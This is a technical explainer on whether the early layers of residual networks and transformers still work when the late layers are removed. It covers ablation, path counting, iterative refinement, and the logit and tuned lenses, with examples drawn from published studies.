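# Do the early layers of a residual network still work as a model when the late layers are removed?

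## What are residual layers, and what does it mean to remove the late ones?

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing that input. The design became standard in image recognition in the mid-2010s, when it let researchers train networks more than a hundred layers deep. Today's large language models also use it.

Every layer adds to the same running total, so the total halfway through the network has the same format as the total at the end. The halfway total might be a rougher version of the final one, in which case the late layers could be removed without much loss. The late layers might also depend mainly on some of the earlier layers and work without the rest. Both ideas are hard to test without specifying how the late layers are removed and what counts as still working.

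### The residual equation

Let $h_0$ be the vector that represents the input, and let $h_l$ be the running total after layer $l$. Each layer computes a vector $g_l$, here called its write, and adds it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + g_l(h_{l-1})$$

Substituting the equation into itself, layer by layer, gives the final total of a network with $L$ layers:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l(h_{l-1})$$

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived this sum in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. They contrasted it with a plain network, where the final state is a product of weight matrices if normalisation and nonlinear functions are ignored. The sum is exact when the connection that carries $h_{l-1}$ past the layer leaves it unchanged and nothing acts on the total after the addition. The earliest residual networks met these conditions only approximately, because they set negative values to zero after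 each addition and a few of their layers also changed the size of the state.

The sum looks like a list of separate contributions, any of which one might strike out. It isn't, because each write depends on the total before it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the case of three layers, which in the present notation is

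$$h_3 = h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2\big(h_0 + g_1(h_0)\big) + g_3\big(h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_0 + g_1(h_0))\big)$$

and which they used to describe the network as a collection of paths of different lengths. The write of layer 1 occurs four times in this expression. Deleting layer 1 removes one term and alters the other two. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, make the same point: if the writes were numerous and each depended only on $h_0$, a network could perhaps lose any one of them, but in fact a deletion changes the input of every layer above it.

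Each layer depends only on the layers before it, so deleting layer 3 leaves $h_2$ and the first two writes unchanged. Removing the late layers leaves the remaining ones intact in a plain network too, but in a residual network $h_2$ is also a partial sum of $h_3$. Whether a partial sum is close to the full sum depends on the size and direction of the missing writes, and the equation doesn't limit either.

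### Transformers and the readout

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most such models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is $h_0$ at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, and describes layers as reading from and writing to the stream, which does no processing itself.

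Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the present one, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for the usual modern arrangement. With the layers numbered from 1, they are:

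$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l)), \qquad g_l = a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. It changes only the copy that the layer reads, not the stream itself, so the unrolled sum is still exact.

The readout follows the last layer. It normalises $h_L$, multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Any intermediate $h_l$ also has the right dimensions for the readout, but ordinary training fits the readout only to $h_L$, so the result for an earlier state may not make sense.

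As an extreme case, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the readout. This model has no access to words before the current one, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

### Four operations that are easy to confuse

Layers of a model such as Llama 3 8B, Meta's 32-layer open-weight model, can be removed or skipped in several ways. *Truncation* removes every layer after some layer $l$ and applies the original readout to $h_l$. *Block deletion* removes a run of layers but keeps later ones. *Early exit* keeps the whole network but stops partway through it for only some inputs or tokens. Further *training* may follow any of these, changing the remaining weights.

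| Operation | Example in a 32-layer model | Layers that run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Remove 25–32 | 1–24, then the readout |
| Block deletion in the middle | Remove 17–24 | 1–16 and 25–32, then the readout |
| Block deletion near the end | Remove 24–31 | 1–23 and 32, then the readout |
| Early exit | Stop after 16 when a rule judges the token easy | 1–16 for some tokens, 1–32 for others |
| Any of these, then training | Remove 24–31, then finetune | 1–23 and 32, with changed weights |

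Truncation and both block deletions in the table leave 24 layers, but they test different things. After truncation, all the remaining layers receive their normal input, and only the readout receives unfamiliar input. After a deletion in the middle, layer 25 receives the output of layer 16 instead of layer 24. If the model still performs well, layers 25 to 32 may be contributing much of that performance.

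Truncation differs from deletion near the end by a single layer, the final one, which truncation also removes. Gromov and colleagues compared the direction of the stream before and after blocks of various lengths. Blocks that included the final layer generally changed the direction most, and they concluded that one should never drop it. Their simplest procedure removes the deepest layers *except* the last. Yet *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work as showing that a model can lose its last few layers, which a reader could easily take for a result about truncation.

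Training the model after removing layers also changes the question. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B without further training, its accuracy on question-answering tests fell quickly towards chance. A short finetuning run, which they call healing, brought the accuracy back to about the level they got by choosing more carefully which layers to remove. They take this as evidence that healing repairs a mismatch at the cut and adds no new knowledge, and they may well be right. But the healed model's accuracy depends on that extra training, and the claim about truncation is about what the early layers supply without it.

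Early exit can succeed even when truncation fails. If half of all tokens are easy, stopping early on those tokens reduces accuracy only slightly, and the full network still processes the others.

### Ablation

Removing a layer is a form of ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output with another value and looks at what changes. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, which for a residual layer amounts to skipping it. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs.

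The algebra in Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, shows that truncation is zero ablation of all the late layers at once. The same calculation is called the logit lens when it is used to inspect a model rather than shorten it. Belrose and colleagues object that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the average of what the late layers add is far from zero, the network may have come to rely on that average as a constant offset. A truncated model could then fail because it lacks one fixed vector, even if the late layers computed little that was specific to the input. Block deletion has a similar problem. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components outside their normal range of inputs,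 and that mean ablation is much less likely to do so. Poor performance after zero ablation is therefore weaker evidence that a layer mattered than good performance is that the layer didn't matter.

### The two claims

The *truncation claim* is that, for some layer $l$ well before the final layer $L$, applying the original readout to $h_l$ without further training gives predictions nearly as usable as those from $h_L$. The claim is vague until we specify how many layers are removed and what the predictions will be used for. For example, it would not be very surprising if a 32-layer model still worked without its last layer.

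The *subset claim* is that a late layer $m$ depends mainly on a set $S$ of earlier layers much smaller than the $m-1$ available. If so, $g_m$ should change little when its input keeps $h_0$ and the writes of the layers in $S$ but the other writes are replaced with averages. The claim is about direct dependence. For example, layer 30 might read only the write of layer 20, while layer 20 reads everything below it. Deleting layer 3 would then change layer 30 through layer 20. An experiment that lets the change pass upwards will therefore find a wider dependence than one that edits only the input of layer 30.

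Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that layer 32 reads only what layer 5 wrote and produces the vector that puts the right token first. The subset claim is then true of layer 32, but truncating the network anywhere before layer 32 gives the wrong answer. Csordás and colleagues report something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, but the layers in that half mattered as much for the output as the early ones. Most of their measurements come from ten mathematics problems, so the result is better treated as an example than as a general rule.

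For the converse, suppose that each layer from 17 to 32 writes a small multiple of the stream's contents, $g_l(h) = 0.01\,h$. These layers lengthen the vector without changing its direction, and the normalisation in the readout cancels the change in length. Truncating at layer 16 therefore reproduces the full model's predictions exactly. But each late write contains all the earlier writes in proportion to their size, so if those are of similar size and point in different directions, no small subset of them can approximate it. Real layers are not this simple, but the example shows that evidence for one claim can't be used to support the other.

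### What counts as usable

At a minimum, a truncated model should usually predict the same next token as the full model. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions in a fixed text at which the two models rank the same token first. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures the complement, the share of positions where the top token changes. *KL divergence* compares the whole distributions. It is the average over positions of $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the full and truncated models give to token $v$. It is zero only when the two distributions match at every position.

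A second standard is similar loss on ordinary text, where loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of that loss. Both measure how well the shortened model predicts text, not how closely its outputs match the original's, and a model can keep its quality while its outputs change. When Dutta and colleagues dropped late layers from Llama-2-13B, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not fall at first, but the number of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost linearly with the number of layers dropped.

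Preserving multiple-choice accuracy is usually a stricter test than keeping a similar loss, though not always. In the healed models of Gromov and colleagues, loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Before that point, loss was the stricter test, because it was already rising while accuracy stayed flat.

The most demanding standard is that the model generates a correct long answer itself, because small rates of disagreement add up. If two models agree on 99% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all of a 300-token answer. Felicio finds that disagreements cluster, which makes full agreement more likely than that, and a different token is not always wrong. But the measured losses are still large. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*,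 Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of a Llama 3.1 8B model and finetuned it on answers from the original. The pruned model kept roughly 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tasks such as mathematics and coding where it had to write out the answer.

Part of this gap comes from the format of the test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, before and after setting half of its individual weights to zero. For 34% of the Russian questions that the original model answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but could no longer produce it. The figure for English was 12%. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped only to third or fourth place in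 the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The experiment kept all the layers, so it did not directly test the removal of late ones, but it shows that a multiple-choice score can hide a model's failure to produce the answer itself.

A model with layers removed can also end its response normally and still be wrong. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent reasoning model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. As the share of layers removed rose from 30% to 60%, the average response shrank from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 512 attempts fell from 5.6% to zero. Many of the wrong responses ended normally.

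## Do skip connections by themselves make a truncated network work?

A skip connection carries $h_{l-1}$ past a layer unchanged. Veit and colleagues argued that skip connections turn a deep network into a large collection of shallow ones that don't depend strongly on each other. If so, removing the late layers would leave many of the shallow networks whole, and the truncated network might keep working. Later experiments agree with their observations, but those observations are less relevant to truncation than they seem.

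### Counting paths

A signal in a residual network can go through each layer or skip it, so a network with $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths from input to output, one for each subset of the layers. Deleting a layer removes the half of the paths that go through it. A plain network has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-110 they had trained to sort small colour photographs into the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The 110 in the name is mostly a count of convolutions, the filtering operations that image networks use. Nearly all of them are in pairs inside 54 residual layers, which Veit and colleagues call modules.

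Researchers removed one module at a time from a trained ResNet, left that module's skip connection in place, and did no further training. They also removed single layers from VGG, an image network without skip connections, using a 15-layer version with equal widths so that any layer could be removed. Removing any layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Removing a module from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect at the modules that lower the image's resolution. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, gave similar results.

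One of these deletions removes the ResNet's last module, which is the same as truncating the network by one module. Skip connections therefore seem to give a network some tolerance of truncation, since VGG stops working when even its last layer is removed.

Veit and colleagues then deleted several random modules at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. The intact network had an error of 6.10%. Deleting ten modules more than tripled it, to around 20%, though they describe the effect of deleting up to ten as slight. With twenty deleted, they report a severe drop in performance. In another test they swapped random pairs of modules, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. They could swap only modules with states of the same size, so the test never moved a module from the end of the network to the beginning.

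They compare this gradual decline to that of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble gets only slightly worse when it loses a few members. They grant that a residual network isn't strictly an ensemble, since its paths share weights and train together.

In their last experiment, Veit and colleagues measured how much of the training gradient travels along paths of each length. This gradient is sent backwards from the loss to the first layer and determines how each weight should change. They ran images forward through the whole network, then on the way back let the gradient pass through only $k$ randomly chosen modules and used the skip connection at all the others. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ grew. They multiplied its size by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient comes from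 paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 convolutions. These make up 0.45% of all paths, because more than 95% go through 19 to 35 modules. When they retrained the network with only 23 random modules active in each batch, so that it used mostly short paths, the error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the original 6.10%.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, used this as a design principle to build shallow networks with many paths, putting several residual functions side by side in each layer. Their 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.37% for a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version had a higher error, 7.37%. By their formula, with the usual two convolutions per function, that version has $2^{69}$ paths, far more than the ResNet-110's $2^{54}$, so the number of paths can't be the only thing that matters.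 The 14-layer result shows that a shallow network trained from scratch can do almost as well as a deep one, but not that the first 14 layers of a deep network would do as well on their own.

### Short paths are not early paths

Truncating a ResNet-110 after module 44 removes ten modules and leaves $2^{44}$ paths, about a thousandth of the original number. (Veit and colleagues give the fraction as roughly $10^{-6}$, which seems to be a slip, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.) Deleting any other ten modules leaves exactly as many. The same holds for paths of one length. When $d$ of $n$ modules are gone, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

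$$\binom{n-d}{x}\bigg/\binom{n}{x}$$

By this formula, deleting ten of the 54 modules leaves 34% of the 5-module paths and 1.5% of the 17-module paths, regardless of which ten are deleted. So if path counts determined performance, deleting the last ten modules would do as much harm as deleting any other ten.

The experiment with many deletions doesn't fill the gap either, because it removed modules at random. If each set of ten modules is equally likely, the chance of drawing the last ten is about one in 24 billion. On average, a draw includes fewer than two of the last ten, and the final module survives in 81% of draws. The surviving late modules may have repaired some of the damage caused by the deletions, but a truncated network has no late modules to do this.

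The gradient result also doesn't show that the early layers work on their own. Veit and colleagues found that training relies on paths with few modules in them, but those modules can be anywhere in the network. For example, a path that skips the first 44 modules and goes through the last ten is well within the range of lengths that carries most of the gradient, and truncation destroys it.

### Iterative refinement

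Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that the ensemble account doesn't explain why later modules still work after a deletion changes their input. Image networks are divided into stages, which are runs of modules between two changes of resolution. They propose that all the modules in a stage estimate the same features, with the first making a rough estimate and the others improving it. If one module is deleted, the next still receives estimates of the same features, but slightly worse ones. New features appear at the boundary between stages, which would explain why deletions there do more harm.

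They state the idea as a condition. Let $a_k$ be the value of some feature after module $k$ of a stage, and let $A$ be the value that the stage is converging towards. Then, averaged over inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

Subtracting the condition for $k-1$ from the condition for $k$ shows that the average write must be zero. Greff and colleagues checked this with 5,000 images in a ResNet-50, which has four stages. In the first three, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from one module to the next, as it should if the modules are refining an estimate. In the last stage, the estimates were too low on average. Truncation cuts into this stage first, so the readout would receive a state with a systematic error.

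Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a more exact form. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the readout to a state $h$. If the last write is small, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) = \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1} + g_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + g_L \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})$$

where $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, which points in the direction of increasing loss. Expanding $\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1})$ in the same way, and continuing down to layer $l$, gives

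$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} g_j \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{j-1})$$

Training lowers the left side, and it can do so by making each layer's write to the state point against the gradient. Each layer then acts like a small step of gradient descent on the state itself.

The term $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is the loss of the network truncated after layer $l$, so the sum is the difference in loss between the truncated and full networks. But training only minimizes the total, which can be equally low whether $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is already low and the late layers add little, or $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is very high and the late layers bring it down. The expansion therefore describes how the late layers might help, but doesn't determine how much the network needs them.

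Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10. In every module, the vector added to the state pointed against the gradient of the loss on average, most clearly in the late modules. One of the networks had ten modules and kept its state the same size throughout, as a transformer does. Its first few modules changed the state most, adding vectors up to twice as long as the state itself, while later modules added much smaller ones. Deleting one of the first few modules was catastrophic, but deleting most of the later ones had little effect. Path counting can't explain this difference, because each module lies on exactly half of the paths through the network.

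They also came close to testing truncation directly. They attached the classifier after each module of the last stage and found that accuracy rose very gradually with each module. Over the last five modules of a ResNet-110, accuracy and loss on the whole dataset stayed about the same. The late modules mainly corrected borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. On the test images, loss rose after the final module, so by that measure a slightly truncated network was better than the full one.

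For an easy image task, then, the last few of 54 modules can be removed with little effect. A ResNet-110 has three stages of 18 modules, and truncation with the original classifier is possible only in the third. States in the first two stages are the wrong size for the classifier, whatever information they contain.

The late modules do similar work, but each seems to need some adjustment to its place in the sequence. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made the modules from the fifth onwards in each stage share weights, both training and validation accuracy got worse. Giving each module its own normalisation settings recovered much of the lost accuracy and brought the error to 6.62%, against 6.13% without sharing.

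### A layer that rotates the stream

Suppose that a network sorts inputs into two classes. Its state has two coordinates, and the readout picks class 1 if the first is larger and class 2 if the second is larger. For some input that belongs to class 2, the state before the last layer is $(3, -1)$. The last layer writes $(-2, 4)$, and the final state is

$$(3, -1) + (-2, 4) = (1, 3)$$

The full network picks class 2, which is right. The truncated network applies the readout to $(3, -1)$ and picks class 1.

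This layer rotates the state by 90 degrees. It adds $(-y - x,\ x - y)$ to any state $(x, y)$, giving $(-y, x)$. The skip connection works as usual. The state before the last layer holds the same information as the final state, because the two differ only by a rotation, and a rotated readout would give the right answer. With the original readout, if inputs point in every direction equally often, the truncated network agrees with the full one on half of them, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

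The layer also passes the test of Jastrzębski and colleagues. If the two coordinates are scores and the loss is the negative log-probability of the right class, the layer reduces the loss for this input from 4.02 to 0.13. The vector it adds points almost directly against the gradient, with a cosine of −0.95 (−1 would be exactly opposite). So a late layer can have the direction of a refinement step and still be indispensable.

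The same rotation can also be done gradually, with the small writes that the expansion assumes, instead of with one write 1.4 times as long as the state. In a network of 18 layers that each rotate the state by 5 degrees, every write is only about 9% as long as the state. Deleting any one layer leaves the final state 5 degrees short and changes the class of 2.8% of inputs. Changing the order of the layers makes no difference. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, the average write is zero and each layer brings the state closer to its final value, as Greff and colleagues require. Yet truncating this network after layer 9 changes the class of a quarter of inputs, and truncating it before layer 1 changes the class of half.

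Tolerance of single deletions is therefore weak evidence that a network can lose many layers, because the small errors from each deletion can add up instead of cancelling. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that resetting several layers of trained image networks to their starting weights together did much more damage than the effects of resetting them individually would suggest.

### Why training may keep one basis

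In the rotation example, different directions represent class 2 before and after the last layer. The layers don't share a basis, meaning a fixed assignment of directions to meanings. If they did, the readout could work on an intermediate state. There are some reasons to expect training to produce a shared basis, and the blogger nostalgebraist gave two of them in *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the logit lens.

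The first reason is that a residual layer leaves the state unchanged if it adds nothing, whereas a plain layer has to learn to copy its input. The network will therefore tend to keep the same basis unless switching helps. The second reason is that most training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If one layer makes a change of size $c$, the penalty is proportional to $c^2$. If $n$ layers each make a change of size $c/n$, it is proportional to $n(c/n)^2 = c^2/n$.

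In the rotation example, suppose that each layer's weights are simply the matrix that turns the state into the write. The squared weights then sum to 4 for a single layer that rotates by 90 degrees, and to 0.27 for 18 layers that rotate by 5 degrees each. Turning the readout instead of the state adds nothing to the sum, because turning a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. So weight decay discourages a pointless rotation, but the penalty for a gradual one falls in proportion to the number of layers. With 100 layers, the sum would be 0.05. In a deep network, even a small benefit to the final loss could outweigh the penalty. The two reasons also make a sudden change of basis seem unlikely, and nostalgebraist was puzzled to find one at the first layer of GPT-2.

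*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) provides direct evidence that training aligns layers. For each module in ResNets with 16 modules, Li and Papyan computed which small changes in the input have the largest effect on what the module adds to the state. In trained networks, these input directions lined up with the corresponding output directions, both within each module and across modules. This alignment was absent before training. It was also absent in networks without skip connections, although that comparison used eight modules because the 16-module version without skip connections wouldn't train. In the aligned networks, the state for an image moved towards the final answer roughly in a straight line and in equal steps.

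If the states move in a straight line towards the right class, truncating the network partway should often give that class. Li and Papyan didn't test this, and their plot for CIFAR-10 shows the regular spacing for only about ten of the 16 modules, with the earlier states clustered near the centre. They also used strong weight decay, which they say strengthens the alignment. They set it to 0.1 for convolutional networks, while Abdi and Nahavandi used the more common 0.0001 for theirs. How much alignment remains at ordinary settings is uncertain.

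Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It concerns a simplified model with two classes, in which training adjusts each layer's linear effect directly, and it proves only that one of the best solutions is aligned. Other solutions could be equally good without alignment, and the theorem doesn't show which solution training would find.

The basis seems to shift between layers in large language models. Belrose and colleagues compared how the stream's coordinates vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open language model. The further apart two layers were, the less similar the pattern, and in many models it changed sharply at the final layer. The change may not be a rotation, but it means that an early state can look quite different from the states the readout was trained on.

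Researchers who need a truncated network to work can train for it instead of relying on the layers to share a basis. *Finding the Optimal Network Depth in Classification Tasks* (2020) describes a ResNet-110 with a separate classifier after each of its 54 modules, trained together with the network and with a penalty on depth. When the penalty was set so that the method chose module 28, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.2%, against 91.6% for the original network. The truncated network is usable at about half the depth, but it makes about 40% more errors than the original, even though training rewarded good early predictions and each module had its own classifier. Without the penalty, the method always chose one of the last classifiers.

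### Deleting single layers from transformers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer transformer. They skipped each layer in turn and measured the loss on ordinary text. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other barely raised the loss.

The result closely matches the one for image networks, including the special role of the first layer, and it has the same limits. Only one of the 32 deletions truncates the network, and it removes a single layer. The other 30 harmless deletions leave the final layer in place, and deleting layers one at a time doesn't show what happens when the last eight or sixteen are removed together.

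Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the writes in Pythia 6.9B point against the gradient. At every layer they did so at least 95% of the time, but the cosine never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.05 is far above chance in a space with over eight million dimensions, where the comparable figure for random vectors was about 0.0006, but it means that only 0.25% of the write's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest might prepare information for later layers or for other tokens, or it might do nothing useful. Reducing the loss step by step is at most a small part of what these layers do to the stream, even if it turns out to be the part that matters for the prediction.

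*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can lose any single layer except the first without losing much accuracy. Accuracy declined gradually as more layers were removed at random, with the first always kept. Larger models lost less accuracy, and models trained on more data lost more, perhaps because they made fuller use of their layers.

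The same work suggests that late layers can matter even when they change the states little on average. Averaged over all positions, the states in the late layers of a vision transformer were very similar to each other. But the classifier uses only one position, a special token added to the sequence to collect information about the whole image. The state at that position changed slowly in the early layers and rapidly in the late ones. Preventing the image patches from exchanging information in the last layers did little harm, as long as they could still send it to the special token. Processing of the patches was almost complete by the late layers, but the vector that determines the answer was still being computed. A truncated model would therefore lose much of that computation, even though removing any single layer would do little harm.

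## What do the logit lens and probes show about intermediate layers?

The logit lens applies the network's original readout to a state from an intermediate layer, so every logit-lens result is also a result about truncation. Deleting layers one at a time doesn't show what the readout would output for such a state.

### Why the logit lens measures truncation

Let $W_U$ be the output matrix and let softmax be the function that converts scores into probabilities. The logit lens at layer $l$ is

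$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The full model's prediction is the same expression with $h_L$ in place of $h_l$.

On a fixed text, the logit lens at layer $l$ gives exactly the prediction of the model truncated after layer $l$. Removing the later layers doesn't change $h_l$, because attention in layer $l$ uses the earlier tokens' streams as they were after layer $l-1$. The truncated model then applies the same readout to $h_l$ as the lens does. The two therefore have the same perplexity and the same top-1 agreement with the full model, which is how often they rank the same token first as the full model does. A single run of the full model is enough to test every truncation.

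Two variants of the lens don't have this property. The plots in *interpreting GPT* normalise the stream but leave out a learned rescaling that GPT-2 applies as part of its normalisation, so they only approximate truncation. Nostalgebraist later tried a version that keeps the final layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + g_L(h_l))\big)$$

This measures block deletion near the end, not truncation.

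### Intermediate predictions in GPT-2

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. Some of the earliest layers gave nonsense. The next ones tended to give words of the right part of speech or style, and later layers improved on these. By the middle of the network, the full model's final prediction was usually already among the top candidates in the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

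The top candidate at intermediate layers often differed from the full model's. After "an aut", some intermediate layers predicted "oreceptor", and later ones changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", intermediate layers predicted "million" and the full model predicted a comma. Both were wrong, since the abstract has "billion". Ranking the right token in the top ten out of 50,257 is impressive for half a network, but a model cut off at a layer that predicted "oreceptor" would still have written "autoreceptor" if it used its top candidate.

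Copying earlier text took even more layers. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The full model predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. In another text, which repeated itself exactly, only the upper half of the network predicted the repetition, even after several rounds.

These are a few chosen passages, not averages over a large sample. The plasma example is still informative because copying a word from the previous sentence seems easy, yet GPT-2 without its last few layers would have predicted something else. The residual stream must have held enough information about "plasma" for the late layers to retrieve it.

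### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues tested it on several families of open models and found that it often gave nonsensical predictions, even though the full models worked normally. They also tested a repaired version, the tuned lens, on the same families.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Works reasonably well; predictions approach the final one fairly steadily | Lower perplexity |
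| GPT-Neo 2.7B | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text, even with the final layer kept | Interpretable predictions much earlier |
| BLOOM and OPT-125M | In more than half the layers, the top token is often the one the model has just read | Lower perplexity; in BLOOM 560M, with or without the final layer |
| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Higher perplexity, with more variation between models | Lower perplexity at every layer, falling with depth |

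A BLOOM model truncated at one of the affected layers would often repeat its last input token, whereas GPT-2's intermediate predictions almost never resemble the input. Both are residual transformers trained to predict the next token, so neither the architecture nor the training objective guarantees that the readout will work on early states.

Belrose and colleagues also measured a subtler problem, which they call bias. They averaged the probabilities that the lens and the full model each gave every vocabulary item over a large body of text, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. One bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically gave a token between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the average probability that the full model gave it. For comparison, the divergence between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75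 times larger, was 0.0068 bits.

The average KL divergence across positions can't be smaller than the divergence between the average predictions. So for most layers, the shortened GPT-Neo differed from the full model by an average of at least 4 bits per token, even before counting errors that depend on context. The shortened model kept its final layer, so this result strictly applies to block deletion rather than truncation. Keeping that layer was meant to make the lens work better on GPT-Neo, so removing it too probably wouldn't reduce the divergence.

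### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds one trained step before the readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Each layer $l$ has its own affine map, with matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$. The vector supplies the average of the missing late writes, which the ordinary lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for changes of basis between layer $l$ and the end of the network. In the two-coordinate example of a layer that rotates the stream, $A_l$ could be the rotation itself, and the lens would recover the final prediction exactly.

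Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen and trained each map to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_L$ is the full model's prediction for the same position. The target is what the model predicts, whether or not it is right, so the map has no incentive to learn facts about the text that the model itself missed. Each map starts as the identity, which makes the tuned lens equal to the logit lens at first. Training takes 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total.

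For the largest GPT-2, whose stream has 1,600 coordinates, the map $A_l$ has 2.56 million entries, about 0.16% of the model's weight count. Training a new output matrix for each layer instead would require 80 million entries each. Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices also took much longer to train and often gave worse perplexity.

The repair worked in every model family tested. It reduced both the bias and the perplexity, and a map trained for one layer usually worked at a nearby layer with only a modest increase in loss. This transfer between layers suggests that the basis changes gradually over most of the network.

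An affine map applied to $h_l$ has no access to the input text or to other tokens. If it improves predictions that depend on the particular input, $h_l$ must already have contained the information for them. The truncated network failed to use that information because its readout requires a different format. Training such a map improves the shortened model, but the truncation claim is about a network without that extra training.

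But some of the improvement may not depend on the input. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fitted tuned lenses to Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, $A_l$ was effectively the identity. When they removed $b_l$, the tuned lens gave almost the same predictions as the logit lens, so nearly all of its advantage came from adding the same vector to every state. Such a vector can lower perplexity by raising the scores of tokens that are common in any text, so better perplexity in those layers is not evidence that the state already contained the answer.

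### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

A trained map could also rely on patterns in the stream that the rest of the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens's prediction. They removed a direction by replacing the state's coordinate along it with the average coordinate, measured how much the prediction changed, and repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Then they removed the same directions inside the model and ran the later layers.

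At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most were also the ones that affected the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens but not the model. But removing even the directions that mattered least to the lens had some effect on the model.

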